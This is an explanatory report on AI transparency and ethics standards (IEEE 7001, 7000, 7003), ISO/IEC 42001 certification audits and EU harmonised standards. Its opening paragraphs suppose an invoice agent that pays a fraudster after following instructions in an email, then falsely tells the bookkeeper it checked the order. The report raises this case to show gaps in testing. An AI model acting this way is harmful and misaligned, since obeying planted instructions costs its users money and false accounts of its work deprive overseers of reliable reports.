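Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent why it paid, and the agent replies that the invoice matched order 311 and that the supplier had confirmed the new account. But the agent never opened the order and just followed the instructions in the email. A tester who checks only whether the agent gives a brief and immediate explanation would still award it level 3.

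A false explanation does not count as transparency under the standard. Winfield and colleagues stress that only information that is neither false nor deceptive can comply, and the definition quoted by Schor and colleagues also includes a warning against statements that are technically true but framed to mislead. However, the level definitions do not give testers a way to find out whether an explanation is true.

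Testers could check the agent's answer by deleting the sentence about the new bank details and running the case again. If the agent no longer pays the fraudster, the sentence mattered, and an explanation that left it out was at best incomplete. For level 4, they could describe 50 suspicious invoices, ask the agent what it would do with each, and then send it the invoices. If it said it would consult the bookkeeper about 48 of them but did so for only 31, its explanations would predict its behaviour poorly. This is the check on behavioural accuracy from ISO/IEC TS 6254, and IEEE 7001 would be much stronger for language models if it required testers to perform it.

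A company can also mislead people by choosing which true reasons to give. One engineer interviewed by Schor and colleagues imagined a malicious coworker who had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and gave the applicant the most offensive one.

Even a truthful explanation may not help people understand a system. *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions* (Zhong, Fraile and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which mothers watched videos of a robot that screened patients for depression during or after pregnancy. In the more transparent version, the robot gave more detail about its use of data and explained how it reached certain decisions. The mothers found this version clearer and more persuasive, but their measured understanding of how the robot made decisions was low with every version.

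Although the viewers were not patients and the study did not test IEEE 7001, it suggests that the kind of feature that earns a higher rating under the standard can make people more willing to follow a machine they do not understand. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

### No minimum level for any use

Under the compliance rule in the 2021 paper, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. The invoice agent could comply with just a help page, even if it kept no record of its payments. The paper calls it misleading to describe a system only as "compliant" and recommends that companies give its level for each group.

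The standard does not specify which levels are high enough for a hospital, a bank or a toy. Winfield and colleagues argue that this depends on the harm a system could do. A faulty autopilot can kill people, while a faulty music recommender is unlikely to. They advise companies to choose levels after an ethical risk assessment, for example under the British guide BS 8611. They also hoped that IEEE would add more precise standards for particular fields, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, which could set minimum levels.

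This is a fair defence of a general standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves risk criteria open for similar reasons. But unless a buyer or regulator steps in, the company that sells the system also decides how transparent it has to be.

### What designers thought of the levels

Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems, including engineers, interface designers and product managers. Each considered one of the first three user levels in one of two scenarios from the standard's annexes. One scenario involves a video site that moderates content, the other a company that scores loan applicants, and the standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for both. Four interviewees found their level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

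Several people wanted something more practical. A product manager said that rejected loan applicants need to know what they can do next, and that information they cannot act on only helps the company justify itself. Others could not tell what the transparency levels would look like in a real product.

The most damaging comment came from a software engineer with 30 years' experience, who pointed out that level 1 does not specify who the users are, what they need to know or whether they have a disability. He therefore could not say whether he had provided accessible information ("Nope, can't answer that question"). If testers have the same difficulty, two of them could give the same manual different scores. The examples in the 2021 paper are fictional, so they cannot show whether independent assessors would agree.

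Most of the study's interviewees worked in France, many came from the lead researcher's networks, and almost none used standards when designing what users see. They saw short extracts from a draft, and their opinions do not show whether the features would help users.

### Use and revision since 2022

There is little public evidence that companies use IEEE 7001. The OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases. Companies may have scored their products privately, since nothing obliges them to publish the results.

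Some researchers refer to IEEE 7001 in their work. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) aligns its use of "transparency" with the IEEE definition, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is intended for AI audits, cites the standard. Neither assesses a product under IEEE 7001.

IEEE's page for IEEE 7001 lists the standard as active and shows no current working group project to revise it or to write the versions for particular fields. IEEE removes standards from its active list if they are not revised within ten years, so this one would need a revision by about the end of 2031 to stay on the list.

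IEEE has separate projects on AI agents. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, cites P3709, which covers a framework and technical requirements for agentic AI, and P3777, which covers benchmarks and performance metrics for agents. If P3709 eventually specifies what an agent must log, vendors would have a log format better suited to level 3 than one designed for robots.

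## How IEEE 7000 builds ethical values into design

IEEE 7000 describes a process for identifying which ethical values a planned product would affect and turning those values into technical requirements. It deals mostly with the work done before anyone builds the system, whereas IEEE 7001 grades a system's features. According to IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), the goal is for organisations to consider values such as privacy and fairness alongside usual engineering concerns such as efficiency.

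### From a book of principles to a series of standards

In 2016, IEEE started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Its main publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out in two drafts and then in a first edition in 2019. According to NorwAI's *IEEE standards on AI*, one chapter draws on two thousand years of ethical traditions, and another argues that profit and gross domestic product do not capture human well-being. These ideas alone may not show an engineer what to change in a product.

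Members of the initiative therefore also proposed standards projects, numbered from P7000 upwards. IEEE (2021) reports that P7000 was authorised on 30 June 2016, months before the first draft of the book, so the book and the standards developed at the same time. IEEE published the finished standard in September 2021 and offers it for free.

ISO and IEC adopted the IEEE text in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure (ISO/IEC/IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2022). The standard is now also designated ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The subcommittee for software and systems engineering, not SC 42, handled the adoption.

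The method is also known as *value-based engineering*. Sarah Spiekermann, the working group's vice-chair, outlined it before the project began. Much of what follows comes from Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, and Winkler's (2023) thesis, *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*. Winkler was Spiekermann's doctoral student and also sat on the working group, but he often criticizes the standard in his thesis.

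### Five processes and eight roles

| Clause | Process | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Concept of operations and context exploration | A description of the system and its uses, a list of stakeholders, feasibility studies |
| 8 | Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation | Ranked groups of values |
| 9 | Ethical requirements definition | Ethical value requirements and the system requirements based on them |
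| 10 | Ethical risk-based design | A design, with its risks and their treatments |
| 11 | Transparency management | A Value Register and a Case for Ethics |

Transparency management runs alongside the other four processes from the start.

The standard defines eight roles: a top management champion, a senior product manager, a system expert, a risk lead, a user advocate, a moderator, a transparency manager and a *value lead*. The value lead guides the team as it identifies, analyses and ranks values and builds them into the design. This person needs to know some ethics and some engineering. The whole team shares responsibility for ethics, so the value lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". A company does not have to hire an ethicist to conform.

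### Describing the system and the people it affects

Suppose a company wants to sell a monitoring system to care homes. A camera in each bedroom would send video to an AI model, which would alert the carers when a resident falls. The first customer has 40 residents and two carers on duty at night.

The team begins with a *concept of operations*, a description of how the system should work from its users' point of view. The standard recommends looking 10 to 20 years ahead and assuming that the product wins a significant share of the market, which makes small effects easier to see. If carers in one home stop looking in on residents at night, the problem is local, but it would be much larger if half the country's homes bought the system.

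The team also lists the people who would use the system and those it would affect indirectly. In this example, they include residents, carers, relatives, and the cleaners and visitors whom the cameras would film. The standard's lists also include regulators, competitors and hackers. A hacker could use the cameras to find out which rooms are empty.

Next, the team examines how much control the company would have over components from other suppliers. It had planned to use a cloud video service that keeps every clip for 30 days, and the provider will not change this. The company could promise residents very little about their privacy, so the team notes that a computer in each bedroom could process the video instead. Winkler warns against settling on components before the team knows what the system has to do.

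The first process ends with legal, social and environmental feasibility studies, which can give managers grounds to abandon the project before they have spent much on it.

### Drawing out values and ranking them

The team and the stakeholders then answer three questions, each based on a school of moral philosophy:

- What benefits and harms would follow if many people used the system? (utilitarianism)
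- What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which personal principles does it affect that people want to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

If the system is meant for a culture with a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition.

In the care home, a relative answers the first question by saying that carers would find a fallen resident within minutes instead of on the morning round. A carer answers the second by saying she worries that she and her colleagues would become less attentive. A resident answers the third by insisting that nobody should watch another person undress without permission. Some residents have dementia and cannot answer such questions, so relatives or advocates speak for them.

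The team sorts the answers into clusters. Each has a *core value*, usually something people want for its own sake, and several *value demonstrators*, which are concrete ways the system could support or undermine it. Here the two core values are privacy and safety. "Nobody watches me undress" is a demonstrator of privacy. The carers' ability to see for themselves whether someone needs help, and to step in, is a demonstrator of safety, because they want it in order to keep residents safe.

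Stakeholders rarely think of everything, so the team uses the law and the philosophical literature to fill gaps in each cluster. For example, it might add a resident's right to withdraw consent if nobody mentioned it in the interviews.

Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can take personal responsibility for the ranking. The team also has to consider existing ethical guidelines.

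The ranking sets priorities for development and is not supposed to trade one value against another. The method draws on the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values have a natural order and do not truly conflict. This is hard to accept when a system must either let a carer see into a bedroom at night or prevent it. For such cases, the standard suggests separating the system's default from its exceptions. The company ranks privacy first and safety second, so by default nobody can see into a bedroom, but a carer can do so when a resident may need help.

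### Turning values into requirements

An *ethical value requirement* is an organisational or technical requirement that serves a value. Some have nothing to do with software. For example, the care home needs to keep both carers awake and free to respond, because an alert is useless if nobody can come. Similarly, Spiekermann and Winkler point out that a shop whose app lets customers call for help has to employ enough staff to answer.

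The team uses the technical ones to derive *value-based system requirements*, which engineers can build and test. In the standard's example, an airport body scanner has to protect passengers' privacy by showing suspicious objects on a generic body outline instead of an image of the passenger. Winkler considers even this requirement too broad, because an engineer would still need to know how much metal counts as suspicious.

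During design, the team looks for threats to each ethical value requirement and adds a technical requirement to counter each one. Where health or security is at stake, Spiekermann and Winkler call for a deeper analysis of how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 could supply some of this information.

False alarms are one threat to privacy in the care home. If the software raises three a night and each lets a carer see into a room, carers will look in more than 1,000 times a year on residents who need no help. The team therefore decides to show carers only a moving outline of a body.

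The opposite threat, to safety, is that the software misses a fall. If the view opened only after an alarm, to protect residents' privacy, a carer who heard a thud while helping someone else could not check the room from where she was. A resident who had fallen would then be left on the floor. Carers must therefore be able to open the view themselves.

| | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Value demonstrator** | Nobody watches residents undress | Carers can see for themselves whether someone needs help, and step in |
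| **Ethical value requirement** | Nobody looks into a bedroom unless the resident may need urgent help | Carers, not the software, decide whether a resident needs help |
| **Threat** | False alarms open the view | The software misses a fall |
| **Design requirement** | No image shall leave a bedroom unless a view is open. A view shall show only an outline and shall close after 60 seconds. | A carer on duty shall be able to open a view of any bedroom within 10 seconds, with or without an alarm. Only a carer shall be able to end an alarm. |
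| **Test** | Record all data leaving the 40 rooms for a week, including during staged alarms, and look for any breach | Have carers open 20 views with no alarm active, and time them. Leave 20 alarms unanswered for an hour and check that all are still active. |

The safety requirement gives a person control over the software but also creates a new threat to privacy, because a bored or curious carer could open views for no good reason. The team adds a tone that sounds in the bedroom whenever a view opens, and a log of who opened it. These measures discourage snooping but do not prevent it, so the team records the remaining risk.

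### What goes on record, and who sees it

The *Value Register* contains the values, the ranking and the decisions based on them. Numbers link each core value to its demonstrators, requirements, threats and countermeasures. If an engineer later wants to extend the view from 60 seconds to ten minutes, she can trace the limit back to what the resident said about undressing. The team can also reopen the analysis if the system affects people in unexpected ways.

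In the *Case for Ethics*, the company explains to stakeholders how it dealt with ethical concerns. The document does not have to be public. The information must match stakeholders' interest and "need to know", and the managers responsible for the work "shall" approve what the company shares. These managers could tell relatives that carers see only outlines, but leave out the three false alarms a night. Winkler points out that this lets managers censor the record, even though the same process is meant to let stakeholders take part on an equal footing.

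### What the case studies found

The published evidence comes mainly from people who helped to create the method. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) reports testing the method in four case studies, one of which involved a start-up that offers medical diagnosis by video chat. Spiekermann and Winkler report that innovation management students who analysed a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways the platform could harm values and 63 ways it could promote them. Across three case studies, participants identified an average of 16 to 19 values each, and the method uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development approaches.

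These figures suggest that the three questions help people think of more consequences. They do not show that the resulting products were better, and a longer list can contain more trivial items. At one telemedicine company, managers had already decided on the purpose of the business and were reluctant to change it in response to the analysis.

Another exercise concerned a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had first read a list of common ethical principles, including privacy, named privacy as the most important issue. A second group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that helpfulness mattered most. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists influence what people notice. They may be right, but only the second group talked to customers, and those conversations alone could explain the result.

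The method was also tried at Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people. In an interview afterwards, Yoma's chief technology officer estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would "definitely use it again". This is encouraging, but it is one participant's opinion.

Winkler ran a controlled experiment on a small part of the method. He asked 293 people, mostly students, what a navigation app should offer. Some answered a question about goals or needs, and others answered one about values. One version of the values question was based on the standard's concept of value. Another 162 people rated the resulting requirements for their effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the technology. The standard's concept made no significant difference to any of these ratings, and Winkler calls the results inconclusive. The participants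 spent about five minutes on the task and did not use the three philosophical questions, so the experiment tested the wording of the question, not the whole process.

A stronger test would have several teams build the same product with and without IEEE 7000. According to Winkler, nobody has compared methods of this kind in that way, partly because of the cost.

### Objections and replies

IEEE 7000 sets no minimum level of privacy, so a rival company could follow the same process, rank safety first and stream full video from every bedroom all night. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, and it states that it "cannot guarantee that the system as designed and subsequently built is ethical".

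Spiekermann and Winkler reply that a fixed list of values would miss whatever matters most in a particular setting, such as helpfulness in the shop. They also argue that the ranking criteria bring in laws and international agreements, so a team that ranks privacy low at first may have to move it up. This is reasonable, but it means the minimum comes from the law. Where the law is weak, the process records the company's choice but does little to constrain it.

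The result also depends on whom the team consults. Winkler notes that the standard lists many kinds of stakeholder, more than half of them experts, but gives no method for finding them or limiting their number. If the care-home company interviewed five managers and one relative, it might never hear about undressing. The defenders reply that the conceptual analysis fills such gaps. However, the team does that analysis itself, with a value lead who also documents concerns and helps negotiate compromises. Winkler thinks this gives one person too much power.

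Applying IEEE 7000 also takes time. Winkler cites estimates of three to thirty months for a concept of operations alone, depending on the system's complexity. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that applying the method to an existing product requires heavy investment, that a company may have to give up suppliers who refuse access to their systems, and that some investors will not pay for this. They respond that the method also produces more product ideas, and recommend starting as early as possible. They list sufficient time and resources among the conditions an organisation must meet, but these conditions appear in the standard's introduction, which is not formally part of the standard. The introduction describes them only as making the standard easier to apply.

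The process could perhaps take less work. Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024), in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, fit it into agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles. Agile teams often describe a feature in one sentence that names the user, the action and the benefit. Zimmermann and colleagues add two clauses, one for the values the feature promotes and one for those it reduces. A carer's request to open a view without an alarm would then end with "accepting that privacy is reduced". This wording makes explicit the kind of trade-off that the theory behind IEEE 7000 rules out, and it is probably closer to how engineers think.

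### IEEE 7003 and algorithmic bias

IEEE 7003-2024 is a second process standard, which deals with bias in algorithms. It covers how to choose data for checking a system for bias, how to define and communicate the uses for which the system is suitable, and how to keep users from misreading its results. Organisations record this work in a *bias profile*. IEEE-USA, which represents IEEE's American members, described the draft as a possible roadmap for fair AI. If the care-home company had trained its software on falls staged by healthy young actors, the software might miss a resident who slides slowly out of a wheelchair. Under IEEE 7003, the company would look for such gaps, test the software on suitable data and tell care homes about its limits. The company would still have to decide how many missed falls to accept.

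## How certification works and what a certificate covers

A company can claim to follow a standard that it ignores, so certification gives customers an outside check. For ISO/IEC 42001, a *certification body* audits the company and issues a certificate if its management system meets the standard. ISO and IEC write the standard but do not certify anyone.

### Who checks the auditors

The client pays the certification body for the audit, which gives that body a reason to please the client. The main safeguard is *accreditation*. An accreditation body, usually national, examines certification bodies and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial. Britain has UKAS, the United States has ANAB and India has NABCB.

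According to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025), the accreditation body examines the certification body's procedures and the competence of its audit teams. It also conducts a witness audit, in which its staff watch the certification body audit a client. It repeats the process every year.

Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. A new organisation has run the international arrangement for this since 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The new organisation took over from the IAF, which covered certification, and from another body that covered laboratories. Some certification bodies still hold several accreditations. BSI, which is also Britain's national standards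 body, has British, Dutch and American accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001.

A firm without accreditation can also sell certificates. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard was out. He advises companies to choose an accredited certification body. He works for an audit firm that benefits from this advice, but the advice is sound because nobody supervises an unaccredited body's audits.

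Canada's accreditation body approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 while ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the specific rules for this accreditation, was still a draft. IAF (2025) quotes one of its vice-presidents as saying that a pilot had provided enough evidence.

### What auditors must know

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifying all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies applying for accreditation in India, reproduces most of the text of both.

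Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work on AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, in the past five years.

The team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits and have worked under an experienced ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Few people met these requirements in 2025, so a transitional rule accepts three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the security standard, in place of three under ISO/IEC 42001. The rule runs into 2027, and until it expires, a leader's auditing experience can be almost entirely in security.

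Together, the members of the audit team must know all the controls in Annex A and understand impact assessment, bias and machine learning. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. NABCB's checklist does not mention expertise in human oversight, such as knowing how people's attention fades when they watch a machine that is usually right. A former security auditor could therefore easily confirm that an overseer exists without noticing that she has stopped paying attention.

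### Keeping auditors and advisers apart

A certification body cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it cannot do their internal audits. If one of its auditors has advised a client, the accepted safeguard is to keep that auditor off the client's audits for two years. Auditors can point out a weakness but cannot recommend a specific remedy. The certification body cannot outsource the audit, and the people who carry it out cannot decide on the certificate.

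These rules limit the conflict of interest but do not remove its source, since clients still choose and pay their certification body and can transfer to another.

### How long an audit takes

A certification body could also compete by offering shorter and cheaper audits. The final draft of the standard, ISO (2025), therefore has a normative annex on audit time, which starts from the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI systems. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives these figures and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

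| People working on AI | Days for an AI producer | Days for a developer, provider or user | Days for a client with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

These are days of work by one auditor, so two auditors can do ten days' work in a week. Part-time staff and contractors count according to their hours. The certification body can then adjust the figure. According to NABCB's checklist, it has to consider factors such as the client's complexity, outsourcing and risks from the client's activities.

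Audit time grows much more slowly than the client's headcount. A producer with 175 people gets 13 days and one with ten people gets five, so a team more than 17 times as large gets an audit only 2.6 times as long. The starting figure depends on the number of people, not the number of AI systems. Ten people who run twenty systems start from the same figure as ten who run one, though the adjustment for complexity can lengthen their audit.

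### One audit from application to renewal

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to draft translations of hospital discharge letters for patients. The company's own rules require a human reviewer to check every translation that mentions a dose of medicine before the hospital receives it. The company has several roles because it builds the system, provides it to hospitals and uses it. Thirty people work on the system, and the starting figure for the length of the audit is 11.5 days.

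**Application and scope.** The company applies for a certificate that covers "development and operation of the discharge letter service". It is allowed to leave out a chatbot it is developing for hospital websites, and does so. It could not leave out the reviewers' office, because the certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company must also declare any confidential material it will not show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

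**Stage 1** is mainly a document review. It usually takes two days at one certification body, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. The auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability, and the records of internal audits and management reviews. They find that the company's internal audit never looked at the reviewers' work. They report this as a concern, and the company does the missing audit before the next stage.

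In **Stage 2**, auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. LRQA also tests how controls function, using samples that reflect the number of AI products or users. The stage takes three to nine days or more according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and one to three weeks according to Sigman.

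The translation company sent 20,000 letters containing doses in the past year. The auditors pick 30 at random and ask for the record of each check. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but does not fix a number. If reviewers had skipped 5% of the letters, or 1,000, there is about a 21% chance (0.95^30) that a sample of 30 would contain none of them. If they had skipped 1%, or 200 letters, the auditors would miss the problem 74% of the time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to include a disclaimer about sampling, and LRQA warns its clients that an area with no findings can still have problems.

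**Nonconformities.** Two of the 30 letters have no record of a check, and both went out on a Sunday. The auditors ask for more Sunday letters and learn that no reviewer works on Sundays. LRQA would probably grade this as a *major* nonconformity, a category that includes failing to implement part of the management system. A *minor* nonconformity is a weakness that has not significantly affected what the system can do, such as a single forgotten entry in the log.

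The company has to find and correct the cause of each nonconformity, and the auditors cannot suggest how. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify the correction before it grants a certificate. If it cannot do this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only needs to accept the company's plan, so the company can receive its certificate before fixing a known weakness.

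The company hires two Sunday reviewers, and the certification body checks a month of their records. Someone who took no part in the audit then approves the certificate, which is valid for three years.

Auditors must return for a first surveillance audit within 12 months, and then at least once each calendar year. LRQA normally visits every six months. These shorter audits cover earlier failures, complaints, internal audits, changes and the company's use of the certification mark. According to Sigman, auditors also recheck a sample of the Annex A controls.

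An AI system can change a lot between audit visits. The company must tell the certification body without delay about anything that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard. If the company replaces its translation model but follows its existing procedure for testing new models, it probably does not have to report the replacement, because the management system has not changed. The auditors might examine the replacement months later if it is in their sample.

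A recertification audit examines the whole system again before the three-year certificate expires. In the meantime, the certification body must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit. It can also make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints. A patient who received a wrong translation and knew about the certificate could therefore complain to the certification body as well as to the hospital.

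### Evidence of human oversight and of user information

Auditors must base every nonconformity on a specific requirement. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has no control for human oversight, so the auditors could fault the missing Sunday checks only because the company had made those checks a necessary control. ISO/IEC 17021-1 tells auditors to use interviews, observation and records, but the rules in NABCB's checklist do not specify what proves that oversight works. Applied to the translation company, the general rules might lead to the following:

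| The company's commitment | Evidence that is too weak alone | Evidence an auditor would probably accept |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer checks every letter with a dose | A written procedure | The reviewer's name and the time of the check for each sampled letter |
| Reviewers can stop a letter | A job description | A reviewer blocks a test letter, and it does not go out |
| Reviewers are competent | A staff list | Language tests and training records for the people on the sampled shifts |
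| Reviewers catch mistakes | No complaints from hospitals | Results from letters with planted errors, compared with the company's target |
| Hospitals know the system's weaknesses | A general warning about AI | A guide with error rates for each language that match the latest tests, and proof that a sampled hospital received it |
| Hospitals hear about faults | A communication plan | The plan and a notice that the company sent after an actual fault |

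The planted errors provide the best evidence that oversight works, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require such a test. If the company aims to catch six out of ten planted errors and its reviewers catch seven, it has met its target, although at that rate three in ten wrong doses would still reach patients. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the company has achieved its AI objectives, which gives it a reason to meet its target but also a reason to set a low one.

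The auditors learn most about user information by comparing the guide with the test results. They could then catch an omission like the missing figure for portable machines in the X-ray manual described earlier, which they would miss if they checked only that a guide existed.

### What a certificate does and does not establish

A certificate is good evidence that an organisation had a working management system within a stated scope when the auditors visited. It does not show that an AI system is safe, accurate or fair. The two vendors of job-ranking software described earlier, with minimum ratios of 80% and 50%, could both be certified.

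ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used, and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bans the certification mark from products and their packaging.

Auditors must determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". At the translation company, auditors would check that someone had identified the relevant privacy and medical laws and was responsible for following them, but not whether each letter was lawful. A regulator could still fine the company, and the certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

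Certification bodies must have insurance or a similar arrangement in proportion to their clients' turnover. A note in ISO/IEC 42006 explains that this is not for product liability, so it is not meant to compensate a patient for a mistranslated dose, for example.

### How scope limits the claim at AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had been certified for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. This was eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. The certificate is useful to a customer who uses Transcribe to turn speech into text, but customers cannot rely on it for AWS services outside its scope.

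Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that Microsoft's certification covers those two products. Such headlines can make it seem that the products themselves passed a test. The software company Red Hat similarly announced that its product OpenShift AI "has successfully achieved ISO 42001 certification". ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to forbid their clients to refer to a certificate in a way that implies product certification. It would be more accurate to say that Red Hat's management system for developing and running OpenShift AI meets the standard.

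The AI developer Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface for software developers. The page directs users of Anthropic's consumer plans elsewhere. It does not give the certificate's scope, so readers cannot tell from it whether the certificate covers every version of Claude or excludes the consumer ones. The certificate itself must state the scope, and is available through Anthropic's online Trust Center. Even if the certificate covered every product, that would not mean the auditors had found Claude's answers to be truthful or harmless.

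Buyers can check a certificate with the certification body, which must tell anyone who asks whether it is valid, which standard it refers to and what its scope is. In exceptional cases, for example for security, the certified company can have some details withheld. To find out which controls the certificate covers, buyers also have to ask the company for its statement of applicability.

### How many organisations have a certificate

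There is no reliable worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey of certificates would be the natural source, but Global STD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its 16 standards. It lists 96,709 valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001.

Two companies that sell related services, ISMS.online and NovelVista, have estimated how many organisations are certified. ISMS.online put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026, and NovelVista put it at about 350 that year. Both figures are unconfirmed, and sellers have a reason to prefer low numbers, since ISMS.online presents the scarcity of certificates as an advantage for companies that get one early.

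If the true figure is near 500, there was roughly one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 190 information security certificates. This would not be surprising for a standard less than three years old. There are also few accredited certification bodies, at least in some places. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 as of September 2026.

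### IEEE CertifAIEd assesses the product

A hospital that wants assurance about the translation system itself needs a different kind of scheme, such as IEEE CertifAIEd, which assesses a particular AI product against ethics criteria in four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE examines the product and the supplier's evidence, and IEEE then decides whether to grant its mark.

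| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | IEEE CertifAIEd mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | An organisation's management system, within a stated scope | A particular AI product |
| **Criteria** | The standard's clauses and the controls that the organisation selected | IEEE's ethics criteria |
| **Assessor** | A certification body, which an accreditation body may supervise | A person authorised by IEEE |
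| **Decision** | Staff of the certification body who did not do the audit | IEEE |
| **Use on the product** | Forbidden | Allowed for the assessed product |

For the translation system, a CertifAIEd assessor could examine whether patients can tell that a machine drafted their letter, whether the system makes more mistakes in some languages, and who is accountable for a wrong dose. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might find the same facts but would compare them with the company's own criteria.

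If a company replaces its translation model, the findings of a product assessment may no longer apply, whereas a management system is supposed to include a procedure for such changes. IEEE writes the CertifAIEd criteria, authorises the assessors and grants the mark, while for ISO/IEC 42001 different organisations write the standard, audit clients and supervise the auditors. A CertifAIEd mark is a judgement about ethics criteria, so, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it does not prove that a product is safe or lawful.

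Few organisations have publicised a CertifAIEd mark. The City of Vienna was an early recipient, in 2021. IEEE uses the same name for a credential for individuals, so a buyer should check whether a supplier's "CertifAIEd" refers to its product or to one of its employees.

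## Why European law relies on separate standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption that a company complies with the European Union's AI Act, even though CEN adopted the standard unchanged in March 2026. The Act relies instead on *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission has accepted one on quality management, but those on logging, transparency and human oversight were still drafts in the latest listings.

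### How a standard gains legal effect

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on *high-risk* AI systems, which could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include recruitment software, so the Act covers the invented firm from earlier sections, which sells software for ranking job applicants. The firm is a *provider* because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The employers that use the software are *deployers*.

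For high-risk systems, the Act sets out the results to achieve, called *essential requirements*, but mostly not the technical means of achieving them. For example, a provider must make effective human oversight possible, but the Act does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react. European laws on toys and medical devices work in much the same way, with standards supplying the detail.

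A standard gains legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. It adopted its first request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and revised it in June 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including logging, transparency, human oversight and quality management.
2. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings and point out problems, but they do not write the text.
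3. National standards bodies comment and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the result.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only this citation creates the *presumption of conformity*. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, an authority may doubt that recruiters can properly oversee the ranking software. If the firm followed a cited standard on oversight, the authority must show that the software still breaches the Act. If the firm devised its own measures, it must convince the authority that they are good enough.

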